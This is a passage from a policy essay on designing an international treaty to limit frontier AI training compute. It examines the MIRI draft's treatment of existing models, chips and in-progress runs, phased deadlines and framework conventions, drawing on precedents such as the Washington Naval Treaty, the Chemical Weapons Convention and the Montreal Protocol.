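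The government could often avoid buying anything. Courts seldom require compensation for limits on the use of property if valuable uses remain, and the draft would still let owners run existing models. Giving inspectors a right to enter carries more legal risk. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit. That exception is another reason to license data centres.

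If the treaty required the United States to move the chips in accordance with its constitutional processes, the Fifth Amendment would affect only the cost. The country would be in breach if Congress did not provide the money. If the duty were subject to national law, Congress could pay to move half the clusters and leave the rest in place without a breach. A federal clause should not affect the company's chips, because Congress can regulate them directly. A national security exclusion could exempt the Pentagon's clusters, and perhaps those of its contractors, unless the treaty defined the exclusion by what the chips do rather than who uses them.

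### Fixed results with a free choice of means

The best argument for permanent deference to national law is that some legal limits will not change. A US president who promised to ban the publication of AI research would risk either defeat in the Senate or a court ruling that put the country in breach of the treaty. A narrower promise that courts would uphold is more useful to other governments. States also have different institutions. China could use administrative orders where the United States would need statutes and warrants, so a treaty that prescribed one method would suit few states.

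The danger is that each state then defines its own duty. Schwab and colleagues found that few of the rules governments had made on their own were binding. The prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's capabilities, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. These governments had no treaty to carry out and no frontier developers to regulate, so a treaty might have led them to do more. But a treaty that simply deferred to laws like these would constrain few developers. Companies would also have a reason to lobby for wider exceptions at home, and each exception one country claimed would make it harder for rival countries to refuse their own companies.

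A treaty can avoid much of this by specifying the required result and letting each state choose how to achieve it. EU directives work this way, and the EU's courts can rule against a government that fails to achieve the result. The OECD's anti-bribery convention asks for equivalent results but does not require identical laws, and it relies on other governments to review each country's performance. That review was slow. Britain ratified the convention in 1998, dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' Saudi arms deals in 2006 on national security grounds, and brought a modern bribery law into force only in 2011, after years of criticism.

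An AI treaty could not wait that long, so its minimum standards should cover things that outsiders can check quickly. The treaty could require every state to keep training runs below the cap, register its large clusters, admit inspectors within 24 hours and be able to halt a run at once. States could meet these standards by licence, statute or administrative order. They could have more freedom over criminal penalties and research rules, which outsiders cannot easily check. This would weaken the MIRI draft's research restrictions, which Scher and colleagues consider essential. But if American courts struck down a uniform ban, it would not restrict that research either.

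An AI treaty must still allow for constitutional limits on inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a good model. In a challenge inspection, a state must give as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may not use those rules to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, if an American judge refused a warrant, the government would have to offer something else, such as electricity records or interviews with the people who built the site.

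The Convention's methods for protecting secrets would need more changes. It lets inspected states cover sensitive equipment and log off their computers, which would defeat the purpose of a data centre visit. The MIRI draft instead allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, and requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This is stricter than a national security exclusion because the treaty still covers military sites. Defence ministries would resist this provision most. If they won an exclusion, it should at least require the state to declare how many chips each excluded site holds, so that other governments could judge how large a training run the site could support.

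## Models, chips and training runs that predate the treaty

When an AI treaty entered into force, data centres would already be full of chips, many of them running models larger than the treaty allowed. Negotiators would have to decide how far the new limits apply to these chips and models. Exempting existing things from some or all of a new rule is usually called grandfathering.

An AI treaty would need separate rules for finished models on a company's own servers, models whose weights are already public, training runs in progress, and chips that companies already own. A government can order a company to switch off a private model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials can stop a training run partway through, and they can move or disconnect chips. Chips wear out within a few years, whereas a model can run for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

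The compute-cap draft has no exemption for existing models. The MIRI draft is more lenient towards models, but not towards chips or unfinished runs.

### What the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft lets owners keep using any model made before the agreement enters into force, whatever its size, but limits how much they can change it. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. The limit covers every process that adjusts the model's parameters, including fine-tuning on new data. It does not cover prompting, so a company could still improve an old model's results by writing better prompts.

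The rule reflects what states could enforce. Scher and colleagues expect many of the 50 to 100 models that exceeded the cap by mid-2025 to have public weights by the time an agreement takes effect. States could limit further training of those models, but not their use.

Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to check whether a data centre is training a new model than to check what an existing model is doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slower connections, which would allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical.

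The ceiling is proportionally tighter for larger models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so one post-training run at the ceiling would add 2.5 percent. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest permitted run would add only 0.02 percent. That model's training compute is 500 times the cap for new models and five times the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Its developer could keep selling the model but could barely retrain it.

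The draft's ceiling applies to each run, and there is no limit on a model's total training compute. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse a suspicious series of runs. But smaller runs need no approval, so a hundred runs just under that level would add almost 10^24 FLOP to a model without any outside check. The technical body might treat them as a single run, but a cumulative limit would remove the uncertainty.

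The draft's testing powers also do not cover old models that their owners leave unchanged. The technical body may test only models that developers train or post-train under the agreement's limits. Yet Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods could make old models perform much better. The body should be able to test every model above the cap, whatever its age.

### Published models, unfinished runs and existing chips

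A treaty can do little more about published models than limit their further training, and even that limit is only partly enforceable. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under the MIRI draft, can perform about 10^22 FLOP a week, so they would reach the post-training ceiling in about ten weeks. Removing a published model's safety training takes much less compute than the ceiling allows. The ceiling would therefore do little to prevent misuse of the models as they are, but it would make it harder to turn them into much more capable ones.

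The draft has no special rule for runs in progress. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. Suppose a company has completed 90 percent of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run when the agreement enters into force. The run must stop whether or not the unfinished model counts as already created. If it does, the remaining training is 500 times the post-training ceiling, and if it does not, the whole run is far above the cap for new models.

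The company would lose less than this suggests, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. It would still have a model trained with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the draft would not prohibit using it. The final stage of training often improves a model more than its share of the compute would suggest, but a company that knew the date could plan to finish that stage beforehand.

The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so neither could finish a halted run if the other objected. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It let a 15-member council authorise, by a two-thirds vote, larger runs for activities considered safe. That would stop either country from blocking a run alone, but both would be less likely to accept it.

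Existing chips get no exemption from monitoring, and the 120-day register would include clusters that companies bought years earlier. Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of monitoring only new chips because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but a million exempt chips would be just as useful to a secret project after the world had made ten million more.

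Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all existing chips, so that a state that broke the agreement would need years to rebuild. They decided that monitoring was good enough and would let the chips' legitimate uses continue.

### The reward for finishing first

The MIRI rule gives developers a strong reason to finish a large run before the agreement enters into force. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100s would complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 58 days. A competitor that started a run on the same cluster the day after entry into force would have to stop in less than three hours.

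Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a competitor limited to 10^24 FLOP would need about five years and eight months to match the older model. But the draft also restricts the research behind this progress, so the older model would keep its lead for longer if those restrictions worked. The training cap and the research rules each make sense for preventing superintelligence, but together they would protect companies that already had large models.

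A stricter cap would make the last large models more valuable, because no competitor could legally train a replacement. Governments would also have an incentive to have these models if they thought their armed forces or economies would depend on them for decades.

A treaty could change how frontier developers use their resources before the deadline, even though it might not add much to the total amount of training. Developers already train as fast as their chips, electricity and data allow, but a company could move chips from research to one final run, or skip safety tests that would delay the run past the deadline. That would increase the risk of creating the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent, at a time when no inspectors were in place.

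The same problem could arise when a treaty ends, though developers would then be stockpiling for the end of the limits rather than training before they start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that if an agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who expect no renewal could use the remaining time to prepare for a surge.

The rule would also favour the countries that lead at the cut-off. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, American models could complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as Chinese models could. China would have good reason to resist a treaty that preserved this lead. The United States could reply that it was giving up the chance to extend its lead. Both arguments have merit, and the naval powers faced a similar dispute in 1921.

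### How the naval powers treated half-built ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five naval powers. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The treaty also covered ships still under construction, which makes it the closest arms control parallel to a training run in progress.

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 ships. According to Dickinson College's *washington naval conference* (2020), his list included four British ships that Parliament had authorised but shipyards had not begun. Britain had ordered those four only weeks earlier.

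The final treaty named the ships that each country could keep. Article II required the three largest navies to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building" (official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1924). The scrapping table gave each ship's age, and the National Library of New Zealand copy lists unfinished American ships such as the *South Dakota* and *Indiana* with an age of zero. Shipyards broke up most of the unfinished ships, but the treaty let countries convert a few into aircraft carriers. AI chips are easier to convert, since a cluster built for training can run existing models the next day.

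The hardest dispute concerned the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that Hughes had put on his list as unfinished. Japan had commissioned the ship less than three weeks before the conference opened and said it was complete. Members of the public had donated part of its cost, and feeling in Japan was strong. In December the United States and Britain agreed that Japan could keep the ship if it scrapped older tonnage and accepted the same ratio of naval strength, as Papers Past reported at the time.

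That exception led to others. Keeping the *Mutsu* gave Japan two ships of the newest design, so the United States insisted on completing two of its own. According to the official statement in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, they were about 90 percent finished, and the Americans agreed to scrap two older ships, the *North Dakota* and *Delaware*, in exchange. Britain had no comparable ships under construction, and the government told Parliament in May 1922 that it had "no alternative" but to build two new ones if it was to keep its place in the ratio (Hansard 1922). Navy General Board counts five battleships beyond Hughes's original plan, all because of the *Mutsu*.

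An AI treaty could run into the same problem. If China asked to finish one large run because it was nearly complete, the United States would probably demand the same for its own developers. A country with no run in progress might then ask to start one. The trade would also be harder to balance than it was in 1922. Scrapping an old battleship reduced a country's fleet, but a developer would lose little by retiring an old model if it had a much better one.

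Naval strength was also easier to compare. The negotiators settled on limits of 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan (Naval Gazing, 2018). Japan got 60 percent of the American limit, although its navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win (1914-1918-online). Japan accepted the lower ratio in 1922 but gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, and its inferior position was one of its main complaints. Negotiators of an AI treaty could bargain over FLOP in a similar way, but two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do.

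The naval treaty also had a close equivalent of the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship they kept, but only to protect it against air and submarine attack. With a few exceptions, they could not improve its side armour or main guns. One exception let Britain finish suspended work on the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown*. An AI treaty could also restrict the purpose of extra training as well as its amount, allowing training to correct a safety fault but not to improve general performance. Inspectors would find this harder to police than new armour, because the same training can do both.

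### A later compliance date in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives existing general-purpose models more time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. The Act is legislation that binds companies directly, not a treaty between states. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), Article 111 required models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 to comply from the start and gave those already on the market until 2 August 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so the 2027 date needs checking against the amended text.

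The Act originally treated high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, differently. As adopted in 2024, Article 111 exempted most of those already in use unless their design later changed significantly. The drawback is that a company can keep its exemption by not improving an old system. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by letting developers do a fixed amount of further training without losing the right to use the model.

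There is little sign that the EU's cut-off caused a rush to release models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the extra two years to comply. A company can meet most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models with documents, tests and security measures, so an early release saved it only some work. Under a training cap, a company that missed the cut-off by a few days might not be allowed to have the model at all.

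A later compliance date would therefore suit some parts of an AI treaty better than others. It could give owners of existing models a year to submit them for testing or to improve the security of their weights. But extra time cannot bring a finished training run under a compute cap, because the developer has already used the compute.

### Ways to discourage a rush

The least burdensome remedy is to make states declare every large run in progress when they sign, giving its planned FLOP, its start date and the share already complete. Negotiators could then name the runs that may continue, as the naval treaty named ships, and treat any undeclared run as a violation once the treaty applied. Developers could keep training, but they would have to reveal their plans to rival governments, and perhaps indirectly to competitors. Some might also start runs just to have something to bargain away. Allowing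 a run to continue only if it had completed a minimum share of its training by a date before the talks would remove most of the benefit of doing so.

Setting the cut-off date before signature would reduce the incentive to rush models to completion before the treaty takes effect. If negotiations opened on 1 March, only models that existed on that day would qualify for the exemption. A developer could still finish a larger model afterwards, but would have to stop using it once the treaty entered into force. The MIRI draft would need an extra rule to achieve this, since it allows the use of every existing model. Companies would also need to prove that their models existed on the cut-off date. They could do this without revealing the weights by giving each government a cryptographic hash of every model they had on that date. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered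 the file.

An early cut-off date would put the financial risk on developers that kept training. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, a 58-day run uses up roughly $125 million of their value, before electricity, salaries and data. If the treaty took effect, the developer would lose this investment and the revenue it expected. But a company that thought this unlikely would probably keep training. By the time the treaty entered into force, millions of people might depend on the new model, and governments would be under pressure to move the date. The date would also have no effect on a model whose developer had already published the weights.

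A freeze on large runs during negotiations would prevent those models from existing. The naval powers came close to such a freeze. Britain suspended work on its four new ships within a week of Hughes's speech, and the United States stopped building the battleship *Washington* two days after signing the treaty, about eighteen months before it entered into force. Those governments could stop the work because they were the shipyards' customers. But most AI companies train models for themselves, so governments would need new legal powers or the companies' agreement to stop their runs.

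A freeze would hurt the leading developers most, because they have the largest clusters and the most to gain from their next models. On the same assumptions about price and lifespan, 100,000 idle H100s would lose about $65 million in value each month. Companies could reduce that loss by using the chips to run existing models, and could resume a saved run if the talks failed. They could not recover the lost training time if developers in other countries had kept training. A long freeze could also help whichever side was behind, since its researchers could keep improving their methods while the leader could not train on its largest clusters. That side might then have little reason to finish the negotiations. A freeze of a few months, renewable only by agreement, would limit this danger.

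Limits on use would reduce the reward for training early even if nobody could prove when a run had finished. The treaty could limit the number of chips running any model above the training cap, or ban the use of such models in AI research. It could also require their owners to give foreign customers access on equal terms, which would make the American lead easier for China to accept. These limits would hurt developers more than the other remedies would, because they would reduce revenue from products already on sale. They would also be hard to apply to published models, which people can run on their own chips.

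Scher and colleagues left limits on use out of their draft because checking them would require more invasive monitoring. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking a model to do, as well as whether a cluster was training one. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute substantially to superintelligence just by being run. If the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled every four months in the sixteen months since then, it has grown sixteen-fold. They accept that once a model can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, a treaty must control its use as well as further training.

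For most existing models, an early cut-off date combined with declarations would be enough. It would remove much of the reward for a last-minute run without stopping work that might turn out to be lawful, and it would spare inspectors from reading users' requests. Models that can do much of the work of AI research should also face limits on use, whenever their developers finished them. Otherwise a company that met the deadline could use its old model to design a better one that needs less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

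## Deadlines and phased obligations

Many duties in an AI treaty would take months or years to carry out, whatever rule the treaty set for existing models. States would have to find thousands of chip clusters, move some of them and train inspectors. Negotiators can allow for this by phasing the duties in, and the method they choose affects what other states can do if one state never finishes the work.

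The simplest method is to define a duty in the treaty and set a later deadline for meeting it. A state that misses the deadline is in breach. A treaty can also tighten a duty in steps on fixed dates. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, first froze and then cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A framework convention usually leaves the limits out. Its parties agree on general aims and hold regular meetings, then negotiate the limits in protocols, which are separate treaties. A state can refuse to join a protocol without breaching any obligation.

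### Two timetables for registering chips

Article V in the main text of the MIRI draft sets a single deadline, 120 days after entry into force, for registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and consolidating it in a declared facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so the rule also covers other chips. The register must give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where they exist. States must update the register at least every 90 days.

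In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a slower process that starts with the largest clusters. Its dates closely match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the training cap at the chip speed they assume.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Date for registration in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
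| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two timetables conflict. A state following the appendix might still be looking for a university's 50-chip cluster twenty months after Article V's deadline for consolidating it. Under the appendix, owners should also have reported all covered clusters by day 100, which suggests that the remaining time is for finding unreported ones. That reading fits Article V's deadline for the register but not its deadline for consolidation, which covers every cluster. Separate deadlines for reporting, monitoring and moving chips would remove the conflict.

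The appendix puts the largest clusters first because they could break the training cap soonest. They are also the easiest to find, since they occupy large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so states could bring most of the world's AI computing capacity under monitoring within days, even if most clusters were still unregistered. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips, so they could also need time to find space in a monitored facility.

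The dates match the risk less closely than they appear to in the table, because each date applies to a range of cluster sizes. A cluster of 999 chips would not have to be monitored until day 100, by which time it could have performed more than eight times the FLOP the cap allows. A cluster of 100,000 chips could exceed the cap within hours of entry into force, so even day 1 may be too late.

Two years is also a long time to wait before covering the smallest clusters. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 16 H100s could do by the end of the second year what 144 could do at the start.

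### A ban that inspectors cannot yet check

The training cap in the MIRI draft applies as soon as the agreement enters into force. But under Article V, a state could wait 120 days before declaring the clusters capable of exceeding it. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap.

Other governments would probably know that such a large data centre existed. One H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the transmission lines and the heat. It would be much harder to tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check how owners were using their chips.

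A state that exploited the gap would keep what it gained. After a four-month training run, its developers would have a finished model that they could copy onto a few drives and hide before the inspectors arrived. They might also claim that the model predated the treaty, unless the treaty had required them to submit hashes of their existing models beforehand.

The appendix would narrow the gap by sending national officials and international inspectors to the major data centres on day 1. Before then, governments would have to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and companies would have to install cameras and devices that limit the connections between chips, so that inspectors only had to check the equipment. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter on day 1, so legislatures would have to act before entry into force.

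Negotiators could instead postpone the ban until inspectors were ready to check it. Honest states would then avoid a period in which they complied while others secretly trained. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would be lawful in the meantime, and developers would have a strong reason to start one. If the ban applies from the first day, such a run is a breach even if it is discovered later, and an engineer who knows about it can report it as one.

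It would be better to keep the ban and restrict the largest clusters until inspectors have visited them. For example, the treaty could allow any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents to run existing models over slowed connections, but not to train anything. A late inspection would then cost the owner money instead of exposing other states to a secret training run. Companies would object that they were paying for the inspectors' delays. The treaty could address this by requiring a visit within ten days of a cluster's declaration, though meeting that deadline would require enough trained inspectors.

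### Twenty-six years to destroy chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention set a series of deadlines for destroying stockpiles. States had to declare their weapons within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for them. The original parties then had to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous category of weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, by 29 April 2007. The Convention allowed an extension of up to five years, to April 2012 at the latest.

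The United States and Russia, which together had declared more than 90 percent of the weapons, both received the full extension and still missed the deadline. By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia just over 60 percent. Russia was short of money in the early years and relied partly on foreign aid. In the United States, residents near depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incineration, and Congress made the army look for other methods.

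Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the supposedly final deadline. By then, states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The other parties had shown little interest in punishing the delay. In December 2011 they voted, over Iran's objection, to let late states finish under closer reporting requirements.

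They could be patient because inspectors had counted the weapons and were monitoring the storage sites. A shell in a monitored bunker did little harm before it was destroyed. Similarly, moving a declared and monitored chip cluster a year late would do little harm, but a state could use an undeclared cluster to train a prohibited model during the delay. An AI treaty should therefore be strict about the deadline for declaring chips and more flexible about the deadline for moving them, whereas the MIRI draft allows 120 days for both.

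A 30-day deadline for declarations would be harder to meet for AI chips than it was for chemical weapons. Armies held the weapons and already had records of them, but companies own most AI chips. The United States did not file its full declaration of commercial chemical plants until 2000 because its implementing law came late. Large AI clusters are fewer and easier to find than chemical plants, so a 30-day deadline might be realistic for clusters of more than 1,000 chips.

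The case also suggests that other states could do little if the United States or China missed a deadline. The two countries own most of the chips and would run the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Each would probably tolerate some delay by the other if it was behind schedule itself. Smaller parties would have even less influence than they had over chemical weapons, because they would have no vote on the Council.

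### Ten more years for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosols, at the 1986 level. They then had to cut their use to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and to 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years.

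The parties to the Montreal Protocol later brought its deadlines forward and turned the required cuts in CFCs into a complete phase-out. Industrialised countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999 and end it by 2010. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund through which richer countries would pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help.

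CFC use in developing countries grew during the early 1990s, as the delay allowed, but it had almost ended by 2010. The main known violation came afterwards. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a study the following year traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. Monitoring stations detected the illegal production because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

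A long delay would not work for a training cap, because a company could rent or build a data centre in an exempt country and train there lawfully. The Montreal Protocol reduced a similar danger by ending the delay for any developing country whose use of controlled chemicals rose above 0.3 kilograms per person. But a country with few chips could go from no frontier training to a very large run within months, and one such run could produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

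Extra time would make more sense for administrative work. A country whose largest cluster has 50 chips could take a year longer to build a monitored facility without creating much risk. The treaty should base this exception on the number of chips in a country rather than its income, because China qualified as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but has the world's second-largest share of AI computing capacity. A fund would also help, because the MIRI draft requires members of the Executive Council to pay for the coalition's regular budget but not for facilities in poorer countries.

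### When the detailed rules are late

States can also miss a deadline because the rules they need to meet it are unfinished. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. Companies expected to show compliance mainly by following European technical standards, but the standards bodies missed their 2025 target for writing them.

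In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that had waited to prepare avoided some expense that others had taken on sooner than they needed to. If developers expected similar postponements under an AI treaty, they would have less reason to prepare for its deadlines.

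The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, the details of monitoring and the methods for destroying chips to unwritten annexes. If the definition were late, owners could dispute which chips belonged on the register, and the 120-day deadline would be hard to enforce.

Under the draft, developers may use only training methods on an approved list for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could not lawfully start one until the technical body had written the list. Delay would therefore make the treaty stricter, and developers would want the body to finish quickly. But delay would also stop harmless medium-sized projects, and governments would soon face pressure to grant exceptions, which the technical body can authorise for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

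The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start when the standards were ready, or on a final date if the standards never arrived. In an AI treaty, such a link would be dangerous without a final date. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could postpone a duty indefinitely by vetoing the annex it depended on. A fixed date, with a simple and strict rule that applies until the annex is ready, would remove the incentive to do so.

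### Proposals that begin with less

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas recommend starting with a framework convention on AI that contains general commitments, then specifying states' duties in later protocols. They think countries could agree on general commitments more easily than on detailed ones, and that a single convention might prevent the United States and China from each leading a separate treaty system. States could also learn more about the technology before fixing the rules. A rushed treaty might lock in poor rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

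Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention because a vague one could be ineffective. It would include specific duties where states already agree, such as a ban on certain highly dangerous systems, and let an international institution check compliance immediately. It would also list protocols that its parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. This plan is sensible if governments agree on a ban, but general support for "safe" AI at the United Nations does not show that they would accept any particular limit on training.

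*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for moving quickly from principles to rules. It suggests nine possible protocols and gives early priority to one on AI safety. A core group of states could adopt it first. To speed up agreement, the convention might create only a conference of its parties and leave other institutions to the protocols.

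The safety protocol would divide AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until adequate safety measures existed. The tiers cover more situations than a single cap on training compute, but states would need reliable ways to measure risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that these methods are at an early stage and suggest relying on the most cautious estimates. A developer and a regulator could still disagree about a model's tier, which is harder to establish than the number of FLOP used to train it.

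A third approach makes the limit depend on the results of audits. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty requiring strict oversight of any model above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and its developer's information security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

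This treaty would initially restrict developers less than a ban, since a company could keep training as long as its audits were satisfactory. But much would depend on who had the burden of proof when the evidence was inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty might rarely stop a training run if the institutes had to prove danger first, but it might work almost like a ban if developers had to prove safety.

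The institutes might also find it hard to act independently. Scholefield and colleagues note that each institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. An American institute would then largely decide whether to pause an American company, and a Chinese institute would do the same for a Chinese company. Each government would have to trust the other's institute to stop a run that might give the institute's own country an advantage.

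Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual, six-stage path to their full agreement. They call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, early research on verification and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, but the limits would not apply until the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and then its controlled development.

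The proposals differ in how they would treat a company that announces a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run six months after governments take their first step. A general framework convention would not stop the run. Under the Cass-Beggs protocol, whether it could go ahead would depend on the model's risk tier, and under the Scholefield treaty, on the audits. In the second of MIRI's stages, the company's government would only have to notify the other side. The full MIRI draft would prohibit the run.

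### Whether the limits would follow

Framework conventions have taken very different lengths of time to produce follow-up agreements. The parties to the 1985 convention on the ozone layer agreed on the Montreal Protocol within three years. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate change convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took about ten years.

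The ozone negotiators had some advantages. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, which would help with enforcement. But those companies have no substitute to sell for larger models, and governments consider these models important to their economies and armed forces. Limits on AI look more like limits on fossil fuels in this way.

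Requiring states to negotiate further limits would not guarantee that they agree on any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must bring those negotiations to a conclusion. More than fifty years after the treaty entered into force, the nuclear powers have not agreed to eliminate their weapons. An AI convention that set a two-year period for negotiating a training cap could also fail to produce one, because each state could say that it had tried.

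Delay is also more harmful for AI than one would expect from the number of years. MIRI's six stages have no dates, so the United States and China could exchange reports for years while companies trained larger models. Each new model would make agreement harder, because its owner would have more to lose from a cap.

Even so, insisting on the full MIRI draft from the start could leave states with nothing. Neither the United States nor China has said it would accept a training cap. A framework convention would at least give them a forum, and perhaps a chip register, which they would need for any later limit. The case for starting small is therefore strongest when the first agreement includes slow work, such as finding chips and training inspectors, and much weaker when it contains only principles.

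A default cap in the first agreement would reduce the danger that a state could avoid a limit by refusing to negotiate. For example, a cap of 10^26 FLOP could take effect after two years unless the parties had agreed on a different figure. Some governments would refuse to ratify an agreement with a default cap, but others might accept a high cap two years away even if they would reject a low one that applied immediately.

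The default cap would also have to fall over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a 10^26 FLOP run in two years would produce a model that would need about 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. Cutting the cap to a third of its previous level each year would offset that improvement, but new models would still be as capable as the first ones trained under the cap. The ozone layer slowly recovered after countries cut their use of CFCs, but lowering the cap would not remove models that companies had already trained under an earlier, more generous cap, or make them less capable. Most of the tightening should therefore come at the beginning, even though governments would find later cuts easier to accept.

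## Non-binding commitments before or in place of a treaty

Unlike even a framework convention, a political commitment does not have to wait for ratifications, so governments can agree on one at a single meeting and start carrying it out the same day. Companies can also make commitments, and in 2026 they made the most specific ones on frontier AI.

### How a political commitment differs from provisional application

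If a state breaches a treaty it is applying provisionally, the others can respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending their own duties towards it. Breaking a political commitment is not a breach of international law, so the others can respond only with lawful acts, such as protesting, dropping their own promises or cancelling a summit.

A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one. Governments that want to avoid legal duties therefore tend to write "will" instead of "shall" and describe their measures as voluntary.

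In practice, a non-binding political commitment can differ little from provisional application of a treaty. Iran stopped provisionally applying its Additional Protocol with eight days' notice, and it could hardly have left a political commitment much faster. Neither arrangement gives a government new powers over private companies. The bigger difference is that political commitments are easier to enter. A US president can make one without the legal authority that an executive agreement requires, and Australia can join one without departing from its treaty practice. Legislatures have less control as a result, although since 2023 American law has required the executive to send Congress the text of its more important non-binding agreements.

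### Why states choose one or the other

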